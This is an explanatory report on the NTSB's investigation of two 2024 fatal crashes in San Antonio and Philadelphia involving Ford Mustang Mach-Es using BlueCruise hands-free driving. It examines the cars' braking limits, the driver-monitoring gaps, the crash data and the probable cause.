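# The NTSB investigations of the 2024 Ford BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

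## How BlueCruise brakes for obstacles and monitors its driver

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hands-free driving hit a stationary Honda CR-V at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at about 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The crash killed the Elantra's driver and the driver of a Toyota Prius that had stopped in front of it.

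The recorders in the two Fords registered no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crashes together and published its findings as *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

BlueCruise is a Level 2, or partial automation, system on SAE International's scale of driving automation. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road, identifies hazards and takes over when the automation fails. Under SAE's definition, such a system will not recognize some objects and events, so a car that misses an obstacle may still be working as a Level 2 car. The driver's job changes from driving to supervising, and the NTSB cites decades of research from several industries showing that people supervise automation poorly.

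The safety benefit of Level 2 systems is also unclear. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, compared Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often, and the institute concluded that these systems mainly offer convenience.

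Two federal agencies investigated the Ford crashes. The NTSB, an independent agency, determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. Its formal finding of probable cause may name contributing factors but does not assign legal liability. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, writes federal vehicle safety standards, investigates possible defects and can seek a recall. TFLcar's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise System* reports that NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation to an "engineering analysis", the stage at which it decides whether a recall is necessary.

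When Ford built these cars, no federal standard set minimum performance requirements for their cruise control, lane centering, collision warning or automatic braking, so Ford chose the speeds and time limits described below.

### The system on the 2022 Mach-E

BlueCruise first appeared on the Mach-E in 2021. Both crashed cars had factory-installed version 1.0, which was still the newest version available for them in early 2024. Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* gives 1.4 as the latest version in December 2026. This section describes version 1.0, and later versions may differ.

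BlueCruise combines two older functions: adaptive cruise control, which holds the speed the driver sets and slows for vehicles ahead, and lane centering, which steers. They use five radars (one mid-range and two short-range at the front, two short-range at the back) and a forward-facing camera at the top of the windshield that detects lane lines and objects. A second camera, on top of the steering column, points at the driver's face. The car also has detailed road maps with satellite positioning, and a sensor that measures the turning force the driver applies to the wheel.

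BlueCruise has two modes. The hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings. The hands-free mode works only in Blue Zones, Ford's term for limited-access highways that its supplier has mapped in detail and that meet limits on lane width and curvature. According to InsideEVs, Ford claims that BlueCruise can operate on 97% of controlled-access highways in the US and Canada, more than 130,000 miles. Both crashes happened in Blue Zones.

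Either mode starts only when the driver is looking ahead with hands on the wheel and the car is centered between visible lane lines. The hands-free mode then monitors the driver with the driver-facing camera alone. The hands-required mode also uses the wheel sensor, and shows a first warning after 15 seconds without a hand on the wheel.

BlueCruise has a top cruising speed of 80 mph in hands-free mode and 113 mph in hands-required mode. If the driver presses the accelerator to go past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode. The NTSB called the 113 mph limit "clearly excessive", though it played no part in either crash.

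Drivers could also use BlueCruise without automatic emergency braking or Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control. Automatic emergency braking comes on every time the car starts, but the driver can switch it off for the rest of the trip. Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is an optional version of cruise control that reads speed-limit signs with the forward camera, checks them against the map, and adjusts the cruising speed to the limit plus a tolerance the driver chooses, up to 20 mph. If the camera and map disagree, the system uses the camera's reading. Without this option, the car holds the speed the driver sets. A lower speed limit in a work zone does not turn off the hands-free mode, but closed or narrowed lanes usually do.

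### Why the car may not brake for a stopped vehicle

A Mach-E has two separate functions that can slow it for something in its lane, but at highway speed neither reliably slows it for a stationary vehicle.

According to the NTSB, Ford designed adaptive cruise control, the system for everyday use, not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the object as moving. The restriction therefore doesn't apply to a car that the radar was following before it braked to a halt, but the cruise control will hold its speed toward a car that was already standing in the lane when it came into range.

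According to the document that opened NHTSA's engineering analysis, Ford's design suppresses any response to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or faster. This threshold differs slightly from the NTSB's, and the agencies have not reconciled the two figures, but both crashed cars were traveling faster than either.

Ford uses the rule to prevent false braking. Radar measures speed well but is much worse at telling stationary objects apart. An overpass, a road sign and a stopped car all approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar. If the software mistakes a bridge abutment for a vehicle, the car brakes hard on an open highway and may be hit from behind. Ford told the NTSB that the system is more likely to pick the wrong target at long range, and that it has to work at long range when the car is traveling fast.

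The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 62 mph needs about 146 feet to stop on a dry, level road if it brakes at 1 g (about the most such a car can manage) and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to build up force. At 74 mph, the same calculation gives a little over 200 feet. At higher speeds, the system therefore has to confirm what it has detected from farther away, where its sensors are least reliable.

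The trade-off is real, and Ford says it handles it the same way as the rest of the industry. But between 65 and 80 mph, Ford lets drivers take both hands off the wheel even though the cruise control is programmed to ignore a car stopped in the lane. Those are ordinary speeds on an American interstate, and the limit where the San Antonio crash happened was 70 mph.

The restriction does not apply below 65 mph, but the car still may not brake because the sensors must first identify the object as a hazard. The cruise control may also fail to slow the car during a sharp maneuver, such as a sudden lane change.

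The 65 mph rule does not apply to the second function, automatic emergency braking. This function is meant to brake when a collision is coming and the driver has done nothing, or to add force when the driver is braking too gently. The software merges the radar and camera data, gives each detected object a confidence score from 0 to 5, and triggers the brakes only for a score of 5. It may therefore not brake for an object that produces a strong radar return if the camera does not confirm it.

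Forward collision warning, which flashes a message and sounds a chime, requires less evidence than automatic emergency braking. It has no confidence threshold and can act on radar alone when the object is moving. Drivers cannot turn it off. A false chime is a nuisance but is less dangerous than false emergency braking, which could cause a crash at 75 mph.

Ford's representatives told investigators that they would not expect the emergency braking of current radar-and-camera systems to detect an obstacle with enough confidence to brake under conditions such as high speed, a stationary vehicle, other vehicles maneuvering nearby and darkness. The NTSB noted that most of those conditions were present in both crashes. Ford made the statement after the crashes and had an interest in the answer, but its account fits the way radar and cameras behave. The NTSB took a similar view, that the crashes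 were probably beyond what the cars' systems could do.

An owner would have had trouble learning this from the manual. Ford wrote that emergency braking worked from just above 3 mph to the car's top speed for both moving and stationary vehicles, and up to 50 mph for pedestrians and cyclists. It cautioned that detection was limited for vehicles without tail lights at night and that other conditions could degrade performance, but it did not single out stationary vehicles as a weakness. The section on adaptive cruise control stated that the feature "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but did not mention that above 65 mph it would not slow for a stationary vehicle. The NTSB called the manual's information on emergency braking "somewhat conflicting", which seems mild, since a careful reader could have concluded that the car would try to brake for a stopped vehicle at any speed.

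Safety ratings would not have helped either. With the cars under no federal performance requirement, investigators turned to the tests that rating programs used when Ford built them. All of those programs drove a car toward a stopped vehicle, but slowly:

| Test program | Top speed in the stopped-vehicle test |
|---|---|
| NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program | 25 mph for automatic braking, 45 mph for the warning |
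| IIHS | 25 mph for automatic braking |
| Euro NCAP, the European rating program | 49.7 mph (80 km/h) |

The 2022 Mach-E did well in all three. Those results are useful for judging its performance in city traffic, but much less so for judging it at 75 mph, when the car carries nine times the kinetic energy it does at 25 mph.

In May 2024, two months after the Philadelphia crash, NHTSA issued a stricter standard that requires new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in both daylight and darkness. At speeds up to about 90 mph, the brakes must at least activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. Most vehicles must comply by September 2029.

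Even late braking would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury. The NTSB estimates that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet from a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a 2020 study of US crash data by Doecke and colleagues, which the agency cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is roughly 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

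Ford has repeatedly maintained that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system. In a statement quoted in *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, it added that its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle." That is a correct description of Level 2 automation. It also means that when a driver approaches a stopped car at highway speed, nearly everything depends on whether the driver is looking, and therefore on how well BlueCruise can detect this.

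### How the system monitors the driver

While BlueCruise is running, in either mode, the driver monitoring system uses the camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing. Ford divided the driver's surroundings into zones, among them the windshield, the instrument cluster, the center screen, the side windows and the footwells. Only the windshield counts as attentive. Distraction, as Ford defined it, means looking anywhere else for more than 5 seconds without a break. The system then responds in stages:

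1. At 5 seconds it issues a first alert. A driver who is looking at the instrument cluster gets a visual message there. A driver who is looking at any other off-road zone gets the message and a chime.
2. If the first alert was only visual and the driver still has not looked up, the chime joins it 3 seconds later, at 8 seconds.
3. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent. The sound turns continuous, and the system adds a haptic alert, one that the driver can feel.
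4. Finally the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if there is no vehicle ahead and the lane lines are visible, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lines.

This is a reasonable response to a driver who stares at a phone without looking up, but any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds resets the 5-second clock. A driver could repeatedly look at the center screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds without ever setting off an alert. That driver would watch the road for less than two and a half seconds per minute. At 75 mph, the car would travel more than 500 feet during each look at the screen.

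Ford told the NTSB about one exception. If drivers are looking somewhere distant inside the car, such as the floor, when they get their first alert with a chime, they have to look ahead for longer before the clock resets. Ford called such cases atypical.

Although nobody drives in perfect 4.8-second cycles, drivers can easily fall into shorter versions of the habit, and the last seconds of the San Antonio driver's recorded gaze show one. The NTSB concluded that a system with this reset does not effectively mitigate visual distraction. It compared Ford's rule with Euro NCAP's current requirements, under which a car must alert the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, and also when repeated short glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. That count resets only after the driver looks at the road for a full 2 seconds. The edition the NTSB cites dates from October 2025, well after Ford built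 these cars, so it is better evidence of what carmakers can now achieve than of what Ford neglected in 2022.

Ford's approach was also better than that of many earlier Level 2 cars, which judged attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. In the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal partial-automation crash that the NTSB investigated, a Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time. A camera at least measures where the driver's eyes are pointing. The IIHS and *Consumer Reports* rated BlueCruise favorably against its rivals.

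The driver monitoring system's camera checks only the direction of a driver's gaze. Ford did not design the system to detect drowsiness or impairment. The Mach-E has a separate drowsiness feature, Driver Alert System, but it relies on detecting unsteady steering, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering. A drunk or exhausted driver who keeps facing the windshield while using BlueCruise will therefore get no alert.

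## The San Antonio crash, February 24, 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on a Saturday, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 after visiting a friend in San Antonio. He had set off about half an hour earlier and was following the car's navigation to a charging station. BlueCruise was steering his Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode in a 70 mph zone. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the center lane, and the Mach-E hit it from behind at 74.7 mph.

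The front of the Ford went under the Honda's rear, hard enough to leave an imprint of the Honda's spare tire on the Ford's hood. The Honda spun, rolled onto its roof and slid to the left shoulder, 143 feet away. Its driver, a 56-year-old man who was wearing his seat belt, died of head and brain injuries. The Ford's cabin kept its shape, and its driver had only minor injuries.

The Ford driver told police that BlueCruise was on and that he had not seen the Honda clearly. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he said. Two weeks later he told Ford that he might have glanced at the center screen for directions, that he remembered no alerts, and that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He declined the NTSB's interview requests through his attorney, so most of what investigators know about his actions in the half minute before the crash comes from data the car saved.

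### What an attentive driver could have seen

The highway ran straight and slightly uphill for 1,300 feet leading up to the Honda, a distance the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. The night was clear and the road was dry. Lamps stood on the median barrier roughly every 270 feet, with more along a nearby exit ramp.

The evidence conflicts on whether the Honda's lights were on before the crash. A woman driving a Chevrolet Cruze ahead of the Ford had come upon the Honda moments earlier, and according to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said its tail or hazard lights were off. Police body-camera video from after the crash shows the tail lights on and a hazard light flashing. Investigators also examined the bulbs in a laboratory and found a stretched filament in one, which happens when a bulb is lit and hot at the moment of a violent jolt. That bulb served as both brake light and parking light,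 so at least one of the two was probably on. All the evidence that the hazard lights were on dates from after the impact, and the NTSB calls their use beforehand possible in one passage and likely in another.

The Cruze driver avoided the Honda. She estimated her speed at 65–70 mph and said she moved to the right lane faster than usual but without jerking the car. By her various estimates, she saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later.

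The NTSB concluded that the crash was not what investigators call a "cut-out", in which a driver can be blameless because the vehicle ahead swerves away and uncovers a stopped one too late for anyone to react. Even on the shortest estimate from the driver ahead, the Ford was about 550 feet from the Honda when she changed lanes. She may have blocked the Ford driver's view for part of the 12 seconds, but nothing was between him and the Honda for at least 5 of them.

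Still, the Honda was not easy to recognize. Drivers on a nearly empty highway at that hour do not expect a stopped car, and from far off a lit tail light looks much the same whether the car is moving or not. The main cue is looming, the way an object appears to grow as it gets closer. At a steady speed, the rate of growth roughly quadruples each time the distance halves, so the cue is weak at 1,000 feet and becomes strong over the last few hundred, when the driver most needed to be looking.

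### The last 30 seconds

One of Ford's telematics programs, which send driving data to the company wirelessly, logged distraction alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Both combined a chime with a message on the instrument cluster. Each meant that the driver had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, or 8 if he had been looking at the instrument cluster.

The driver monitoring system saved his gaze direction five times a second for the final 5 seconds, and the NTSB published the sequence. The distances below assume a steady 74.7 mph.

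| Seconds before impact | Where he was looking | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Center screen | 1.4 s | 550 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 395 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Center screen | 1.6 s | 350 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 175 ft |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Center screen | 1.0 s | 130 ft |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 20 ft |

The driver looked at the road for a total of 1 second out of 5. (An earlier passage of the NTSB's report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single glance at the road.) The software classified him as attentive throughout those 5 seconds, with medium to high confidence, because every glance at the windshield restarted its 5-second timer. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens advise designers to keep each look away from the road under 2 seconds. A limit like that would not have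 caught him either, because all his looks away were shorter.

The camera also saved one photograph, from 2 seconds before impact. It shows the driver sitting upright with his head on or near the headrest, turned slightly to the right, with his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, though the photograph might suggest he was nodding off. The gaze data show him looking at the center screen at that moment, and lowered eyes can look half shut in a photograph.

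The driver might have stopped in time if he had noticed the Honda 3.6 seconds before impact, during one of those glances. The agency cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance at something inside the car, and 2 seconds after a glance longer than 1.6 seconds. If he had braked as hard as the car could, he would have stopped about 20 feet short with a 1.5-second response, but hit the Honda at about 31 mph with a 2-second response. By his next look at the road, 1.6 seconds before impact, he had practically no time left to brake.

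People are poor at recognizing anything unexpected in a 0.4-second glance, though. In laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), viewers could spot a hazard 80% of the time from between a quarter and just under half a second of driving footage, but half of the clips contained one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) reduced hazards to 1% of clips, viewers missed 57% of them, and a stopped car on an open interstate is even rarer than that.

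### Whether another alert would have helped

The NTSB says Ford's system should have judged the pattern of the driver's glances over a longer period. Its model is Euro NCAP's rule on repeated short glances, which allows a driver to look away from the road for a total of 10 seconds in any 30 and resets the count when the driver looks back at the road for 2 seconds.

The NTSB counted 14–20 seconds of looking away in the last 30 seconds before impact, but the data support a minimum of only 10–13. The agency allowed 5 or 8 seconds for each of two alerts and added 4 seconds of screen time at the end. But an alert comes at the end of a long look away, and the first sounded 29 seconds before impact, so only 1 second of that look fell within the 30-second window. Adding 5 or 8 seconds for the second alert and the final 4 seconds gives 10–13. The agency's range fits a window of 34 to 37 seconds. The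 true figure may be higher than either range, because glances too short to trigger an alert were not recorded until the final 5 seconds.

Even 10 seconds would seem to meet Euro NCAP's threshold, but it's not clear that a car following the rule would have sounded another alert in time. That depends on what the driver did between 8 and 5 seconds before impact, for which there is no detailed gaze data. He must have looked up, because the system was rating him attentive again by the end of that period. If he looked at the road for 2 seconds, Euro NCAP's count would have reset to zero, and the 4 seconds he then spent looking at the screen would not have triggered an alert. If he only glanced up, the count would have continued, and an extra alert might have come early enough to help or only a fraction of a second before the crash.

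Under Euro NCAP's 3-second limit on a single look away from the road, the driver would have received the alert at least 10 seconds before impact instead of 8. The Honda was then at least 1,100 feet away, and its apparent size was growing more slowly.

The alert the driver got 8 seconds before impact was well timed, which is a bigger problem for the case for better alerts. The Honda was then about 880 feet ahead, within his line of sight, and he had room to brake gently, but he looked up and then back at the screen.

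He did respond to other alerts. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and alerted him to hold the wheel, and both times the car registered his hands within 2 seconds. The car could verify that he was holding the wheel, but after a distraction alert it counted him as watching the road if he looked at it for a fifth of a second. Of Euro NCAP's requirements, the 2-second look would therefore probably have helped most, if months of driving with it had taught him that a quick glance was not enough. A third chime that night seems less likely to have helped. The NTSB writes only that the failure to count repeated short glances "may have been a factor".

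### The recording that failed

The car's BlueCruise module saved nothing about the San Antonio crash, so it left no record of whether or how the car's sensors detected the Honda. The module is supposed to save the radar and camera detections around a crash, the software's confidence in them, any collision warning, and forward-facing images from 2 seconds before impact to 3 seconds after.

Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost the power it needed to store the data. Police video shows the Ford's hazard lights flashing afterward, so the car still had power, although the supply to that one module could have failed. The NTSB could not determine why the data was not stored.

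Data from other recorders show that automatic emergency braking was switched on but never requested braking. Adaptive cruise control would not have slowed the car either, because Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Nobody knows whether the radar detected the Honda or whether the forward collision warning sounded. The driver did not remember a warning, but he also did not remember the two distraction alerts.

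Ford's other data also have gaps. A telematics program that logs BlueCruise continuously covered 10 minutes of the trip and stopped about five and a half minutes before the crash. No recorder in the car logs whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on, though its status would hardly have mattered here, because the driver was only about 5 mph over the limit and the feature allows up to 20 mph over.

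None of this broke a rule, because federal regulations specify what an event data recorder must save about a car's motion in a crash but do not require any record of what the driver-assistance system was doing. Ford collected the gaze data voluntarily, and investigators needed the company's help to decrypt them.

### Braking from 146 feet

To assess whether better automatic braking could have saved the Honda's driver, the NTSB used Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). This 2024 standard requires new cars to be able to stop short of a stationary vehicle from 62 mph, even at night on low beams. The agency calculated that such a stop takes 146 feet: 18 feet while the brakes build up force and 128 feet while the car slows at 1 g.

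If the car were traveling at 74 mph and began to brake at the same distance, 146 feet, it would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph, with little more than a quarter of its original energy. (Recalculating gives 38 to 42 mph, depending on whether the brakes slow the car at all in the 0.2 seconds before they reach full force.) The chance of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76% to less than 1%. In San Antonio, the Ford was 146 feet from the Honda 1.3 seconds before impact, during the driver's last look at the road, which lasted 0.4 seconds.

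Those injury figures are averages over many rear-end crashes. In this one, at nearly 75 mph, the man in the 2022 Ford had minor injuries, while the man in the 25-year-old Honda died. At 39 mph, the risk to the man in the Honda may not have been under 1%, though it would surely have been much lower than at nearly 75 mph.

The example also assumes earlier braking than the law requires. Above 62 mph, FMVSS 127 requires only that the brakes activate before impact. A car that began braking only 50 feet away would apparently comply, but by the same arithmetic would still hit at about 68 mph. A manufacturer whose sensors can reliably detect a stopped car at 146 feet has little reason to delay braking that long, but the NTSB calls the benefit above 62 mph speculative.

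The standard does not apply to the 2022 Mach-E. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for most new vehicles from September 1, 2029 to September 1, 2031. The proposal is open to public comment and the 2029 date stands for now, although NHTSA's announcement is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month at the government's request, and in March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court it was preparing a two-year extension.

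NHTSA's stated reason for the delay is that the technology has advanced more slowly than it expected. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Those were the conditions in San Antonio, so the results lend some support to Ford's claim that the crash was beyond what current radar-and-camera systems could handle. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and "particularly confounding" while NHTSA's parent department was speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars that depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

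### Probable cause

Investigators never learned why the Honda was stopped in the lane. Its gear selector was stuck in drive and its fuel tank had a crack, probably from the crash. It may have run out of fuel or lost power, or its driver may have stopped it. His blood alcohol was 0.326 grams per deciliter, about four times the 0.08 at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated. That much alcohol can make an occasional drinker pass out, but the NTSB did not know his tolerance. He also had heart disease, but investigators found no specific sign that it had incapacitated him.

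The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It found that the Ford's automation, including its emergency braking, contributed to the crash because it could not detect and respond to the Honda. It also cited as a contributing factor the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver's impairment.

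The finding of distraction is solid because the gaze data and the driver's own account agree. However, he also had a second phone with an internet calling number, and Google never supplied the records despite several subpoenas. The conclusion that he was sober is based on a roadside police evaluation, because Texas does not automatically require toxicology tests after a fatal crash. The BlueCruise module held no data, so the conclusion that the system failed to detect the Honda is an inference from the car's failure to brake.

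Overreliance is also an inference, though a reasonable one. People look at navigation screens in cars without automation too, but hardly anyone could keep a car in its lane by hand at 75 mph while watching the road for only one second in five. The driver had bought the Mach-E new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, enough to learn that BlueCruise would usually hold the lane without him.

The NTSB did not mention the driver monitoring system in its probable cause, but in separate findings it criticized the timer reset as a weakness that the crash revealed. That distinction seems reasonable, because the driver had already received two alerts in half a minute and had gone back to looking at the screen after both.

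## The Philadelphia crash, March 3, 2024

At 3:16 a.m. on a Sunday, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E north on Interstate 95 near Philadelphia's Betsy Ross Bridge. BlueCruise was steering in hands-free mode in the left lane of a construction zone, where the speed limit dropped from 55 to 45 mph. The car was traveling at 72.4 mph when it hit the back of a stopped Hyundai Elantra.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a stalled Toyota Prius. He was getting out of his car when the Ford hit it, and the Prius driver was standing near the Elantra's left side. The impact drove the Elantra into the Prius and pushed both cars into a Toyota Corolla passing in the center lane. It also threw the Prius driver over the median barrier into the southbound lanes, where at least one more vehicle hit him. Both men died. The Ford driver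 had minor injuries, and the Corolla driver was unhurt.

Accounts differ on where the stopped cars were. An image from the Ford's forward camera shows the Elantra in the left lane, with its left rear tire near the shoulder line. NBC Philadelphia (2024), citing state police, reported that the Elantra was on the left shoulder and the Prius was partly in the lane, but the shoulder was only 4.5 feet wide.

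The Corolla driver told police that the stopped Elantra had its hazard lights on. The Ford's saved images, at 120 by 160 pixels, are too coarse to distinguish lit lamps from reflections of the Ford's own headlights. The NTSB acknowledges this, yet its analysis counts the Elantra's "illuminated rear lights" among the cues a driver should have noticed. The Corolla driver's account makes it plausible that the lights were on.

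A telematics log of parts of the Ford's trip shows the car traveling at 77–78 mph between 113 and 86 seconds before impact, when it entered hands-free mode. At that speed, it was still about half a mile short of the first sign warning of the lower limit. A distraction alert chimed 26 seconds before impact, and 3 seconds later the system registered the driver's eyes on the road. The driver later told police that the car had been in "auto drive" and that she had been going no more than 64 mph.

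### The last two seconds of sensor data

The BlueCruise module saved data in the Philadelphia crash, unlike in San Antonio. It recorded five readings a second, starting 2 seconds before impact. The readings cover only the lead vehicle, which is the vehicle the software judged to be ahead in the Ford's lane. The distances to the Elantra given below are estimates based on the Ford's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Lead vehicle reported by the software |
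|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 209 and 188 ft | Moving vehicle, 233 ft ahead and 15–16 ft to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 167 to 63 ft | None |
| 0.4 | 42 ft | Stationary vehicle, 49 ft ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 | 21 ft | Stationary vehicle, 26 ft ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0 | 0 ft | Stationary vehicle, confidence 0; collision warning requested |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis. Its driver told police that she had been in the left lane, swerved to avoid the stopped cars and lost control. She hit the barriers farther up the road but was not hurt. Two seconds before the Ford's impact, the Genesis was already in the center lane, just past the Elantra, and the NTSB estimates it was traveling at 48–49 mph.

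For the next second or so, the software reported no vehicle, though the Elantra was in the lane and well within the 492 feet that the log covers. The forward camera had a view of the Elantra, and an image saved 1 second before impact shows it about 100 feet away, with what looks like a person beside it. The camera system registered no threat and logged no blockage that would explain the failure.

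The Elantra first appeared in the log 0.4 seconds before impact, most likely because of a radar return that the camera did not confirm. The detection had a confidence score of 0, and automatic braking required a 5. In the last 0.2 seconds, the software requested a collision warning, but the module does not record whether the driver received it.

Full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed by only perhaps 4 to 7 mph. Two seconds before impact, the Elantra was 209 feet away. The method the NTSB used for its braking estimates gives a stopping distance of about 190 feet for a car traveling at 71 mph. Automatic braking could therefore have prevented the collision only if the software had recognized the Elantra almost as soon as the recording begins.

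### How long the Elantra was in view

A human driver needs more warning than that, and the recording starts too late to show how much this driver had. A gentle right curve and a slight crest in the highway limited the view of the Elantra to about 524 feet, or 5 seconds at 71 mph. The Genesis may have blocked that view for part of the time, but it had left the lane by 2 seconds before impact, so the Ford driver probably had a clear view of the Elantra for 2 to 5 seconds.

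A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the faster of the two averages from Horrey and Wickens's simulator study, and then brakes as hard as the car can needs about 345 feet to stop from 71 mph. A car traveling at that speed covers this distance in 3.3 seconds. A sober driver who was watching the road could therefore have stopped only if the Genesis moved over early enough. Swerving was also risky because the Corolla was passing on the right and there was a steel barrier on the left.

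The NTSB ruled out a "cut-out" in San Antonio but wrote that it could not determine whether the Philadelphia crash involved one. Euro NCAP's cut-out tests expose the hidden vehicle 2 or 3 seconds before a collision, which is within the range possible in Philadelphia. Yet the NTSB's formal findings state that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and start an evasive maneuver. Its analysis supports the narrower claim that an attentive driver traveling at the posted limit would probably have had time.

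The Genesis driver's experience suggests the hazard was hard to avoid even for an attentive driver. The police report did not indicate that she was distracted or impaired, and she avoided the Elantra only by swerving, which made her lose control. But her speed before she swerved is unknown, so she may also have been driving too fast.

### The object in the driver's hand

According to the driver monitoring system, the Ford driver was looking at the windshield throughout the last 5 seconds before impact. The system rated her attentive with high confidence. But the one photograph it saved, from 2 seconds before impact, shows her upright with both eyes open, holding a dark object with a straight lower edge in her left hand, her thumb wrapped around the side facing her. Investigators determined that the object was at the top of the steering wheel and her forearms were resting on the wheel. They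 concluded that the object was likely a cell phone.

Phone company records show she made a 5-second call nine minutes before the crash, when the car was already switched on but may have been parked. She was not on a call or sending an ordinary text message at the time of impact, but the records would not show whether she was using an app. The NTSB never obtained the phone, and the state police could not download its data.

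To find out whether the monitoring system would detect a phone held there, investigators re-created her position on November 21, 2024, in a parked 2022 Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted the steering column until the live camera view matched the crash photograph, then positioned a stand-in driver so that his face, shoulders, forearms and fingers appeared where hers had. He held a 6-by-3-inch phone with only its bottom edge visible to the camera. Ford connected a display that showed how the software classified his gaze as he looked at the phone and at markers around the windshield.

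| Where the stand-in looked | No phone | Phone held vertically | Phone held horizontally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Markers low on the windshield | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Markers just below the windshield | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments; alternated with windshield on the left |

The software counts looking at the instruments as off-road, so it classified nearly everything correctly except the phone. The camera is on the steering column and can't see what is between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It measures the direction of the driver's gaze but not how far away the driver is focusing, so the system can't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone that sticks up in the same direction.

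The test used one stand-in, who was 3 inches taller than the driver, and based her posture on a single photograph. It shows only that the driver could have been looking at a phone without triggering an alert. Someone who had drunk as much as the NTSB estimates she had might also look straight at a stopped car and fail to react.

Phone use is still a reasonable inference, since there are few other reasons to hold an object in front of one's face while driving at 71 mph. The NTSB also infers a purpose, writing that the driver "likely used her phone to avoid receiving distraction alerts". The alert 26 seconds before the crash would have given her a motive, but the top of the wheel is also a convenient place to hold a phone.

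Euro NCAP's current protocol requires driver monitoring to detect phone use, including a phone held at the 9–11 or 1–3 o'clock position on the steering wheel, just below the driver's view through the windshield. The NTSB lists Ford's inability to do this as a shortcoming. It's unclear whether a system built to pass that test would have caught a phone at the top of the wheel, overlapping the view of the road. The IIHS also tests for physical distraction by having a driver hold a phone-shaped object.

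### Speed in the work zone

The construction zone had 45 mph signs at four points over the last mile before the crash. BlueCruise did not adjust for the construction zone, such as by lowering its top speed or giving distraction alerts earlier. The lanes had narrowed from 12 feet to 11, still wide enough for hands-free driving.

At 45 mph, the driver would have had up to 7.9 seconds to see the Elantra instead of 5. With a 1.5-second response, a driver at that speed can stop in about 180 feet, less than the 209 feet between the Ford and the Elantra when the sensor recording begins. With a 2-second response, the car would hit the Elantra at about 11 mph. At 71 mph, it would hit the Elantra at about 64 mph even with the faster response. An attentive driver obeying the limit could therefore probably have avoided a deadly crash, even if the Genesis had blocked her view of the Elantra until the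 last possible moment. The argument that her speed contributed to the deadly crash is thus stronger than the argument that any attentive driver would have stopped.

The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's own systems would also have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash, because the Mach-E had done well in tests at around that speed. A car built to FMVSS 127 would have to avoid the collision at 45 mph.

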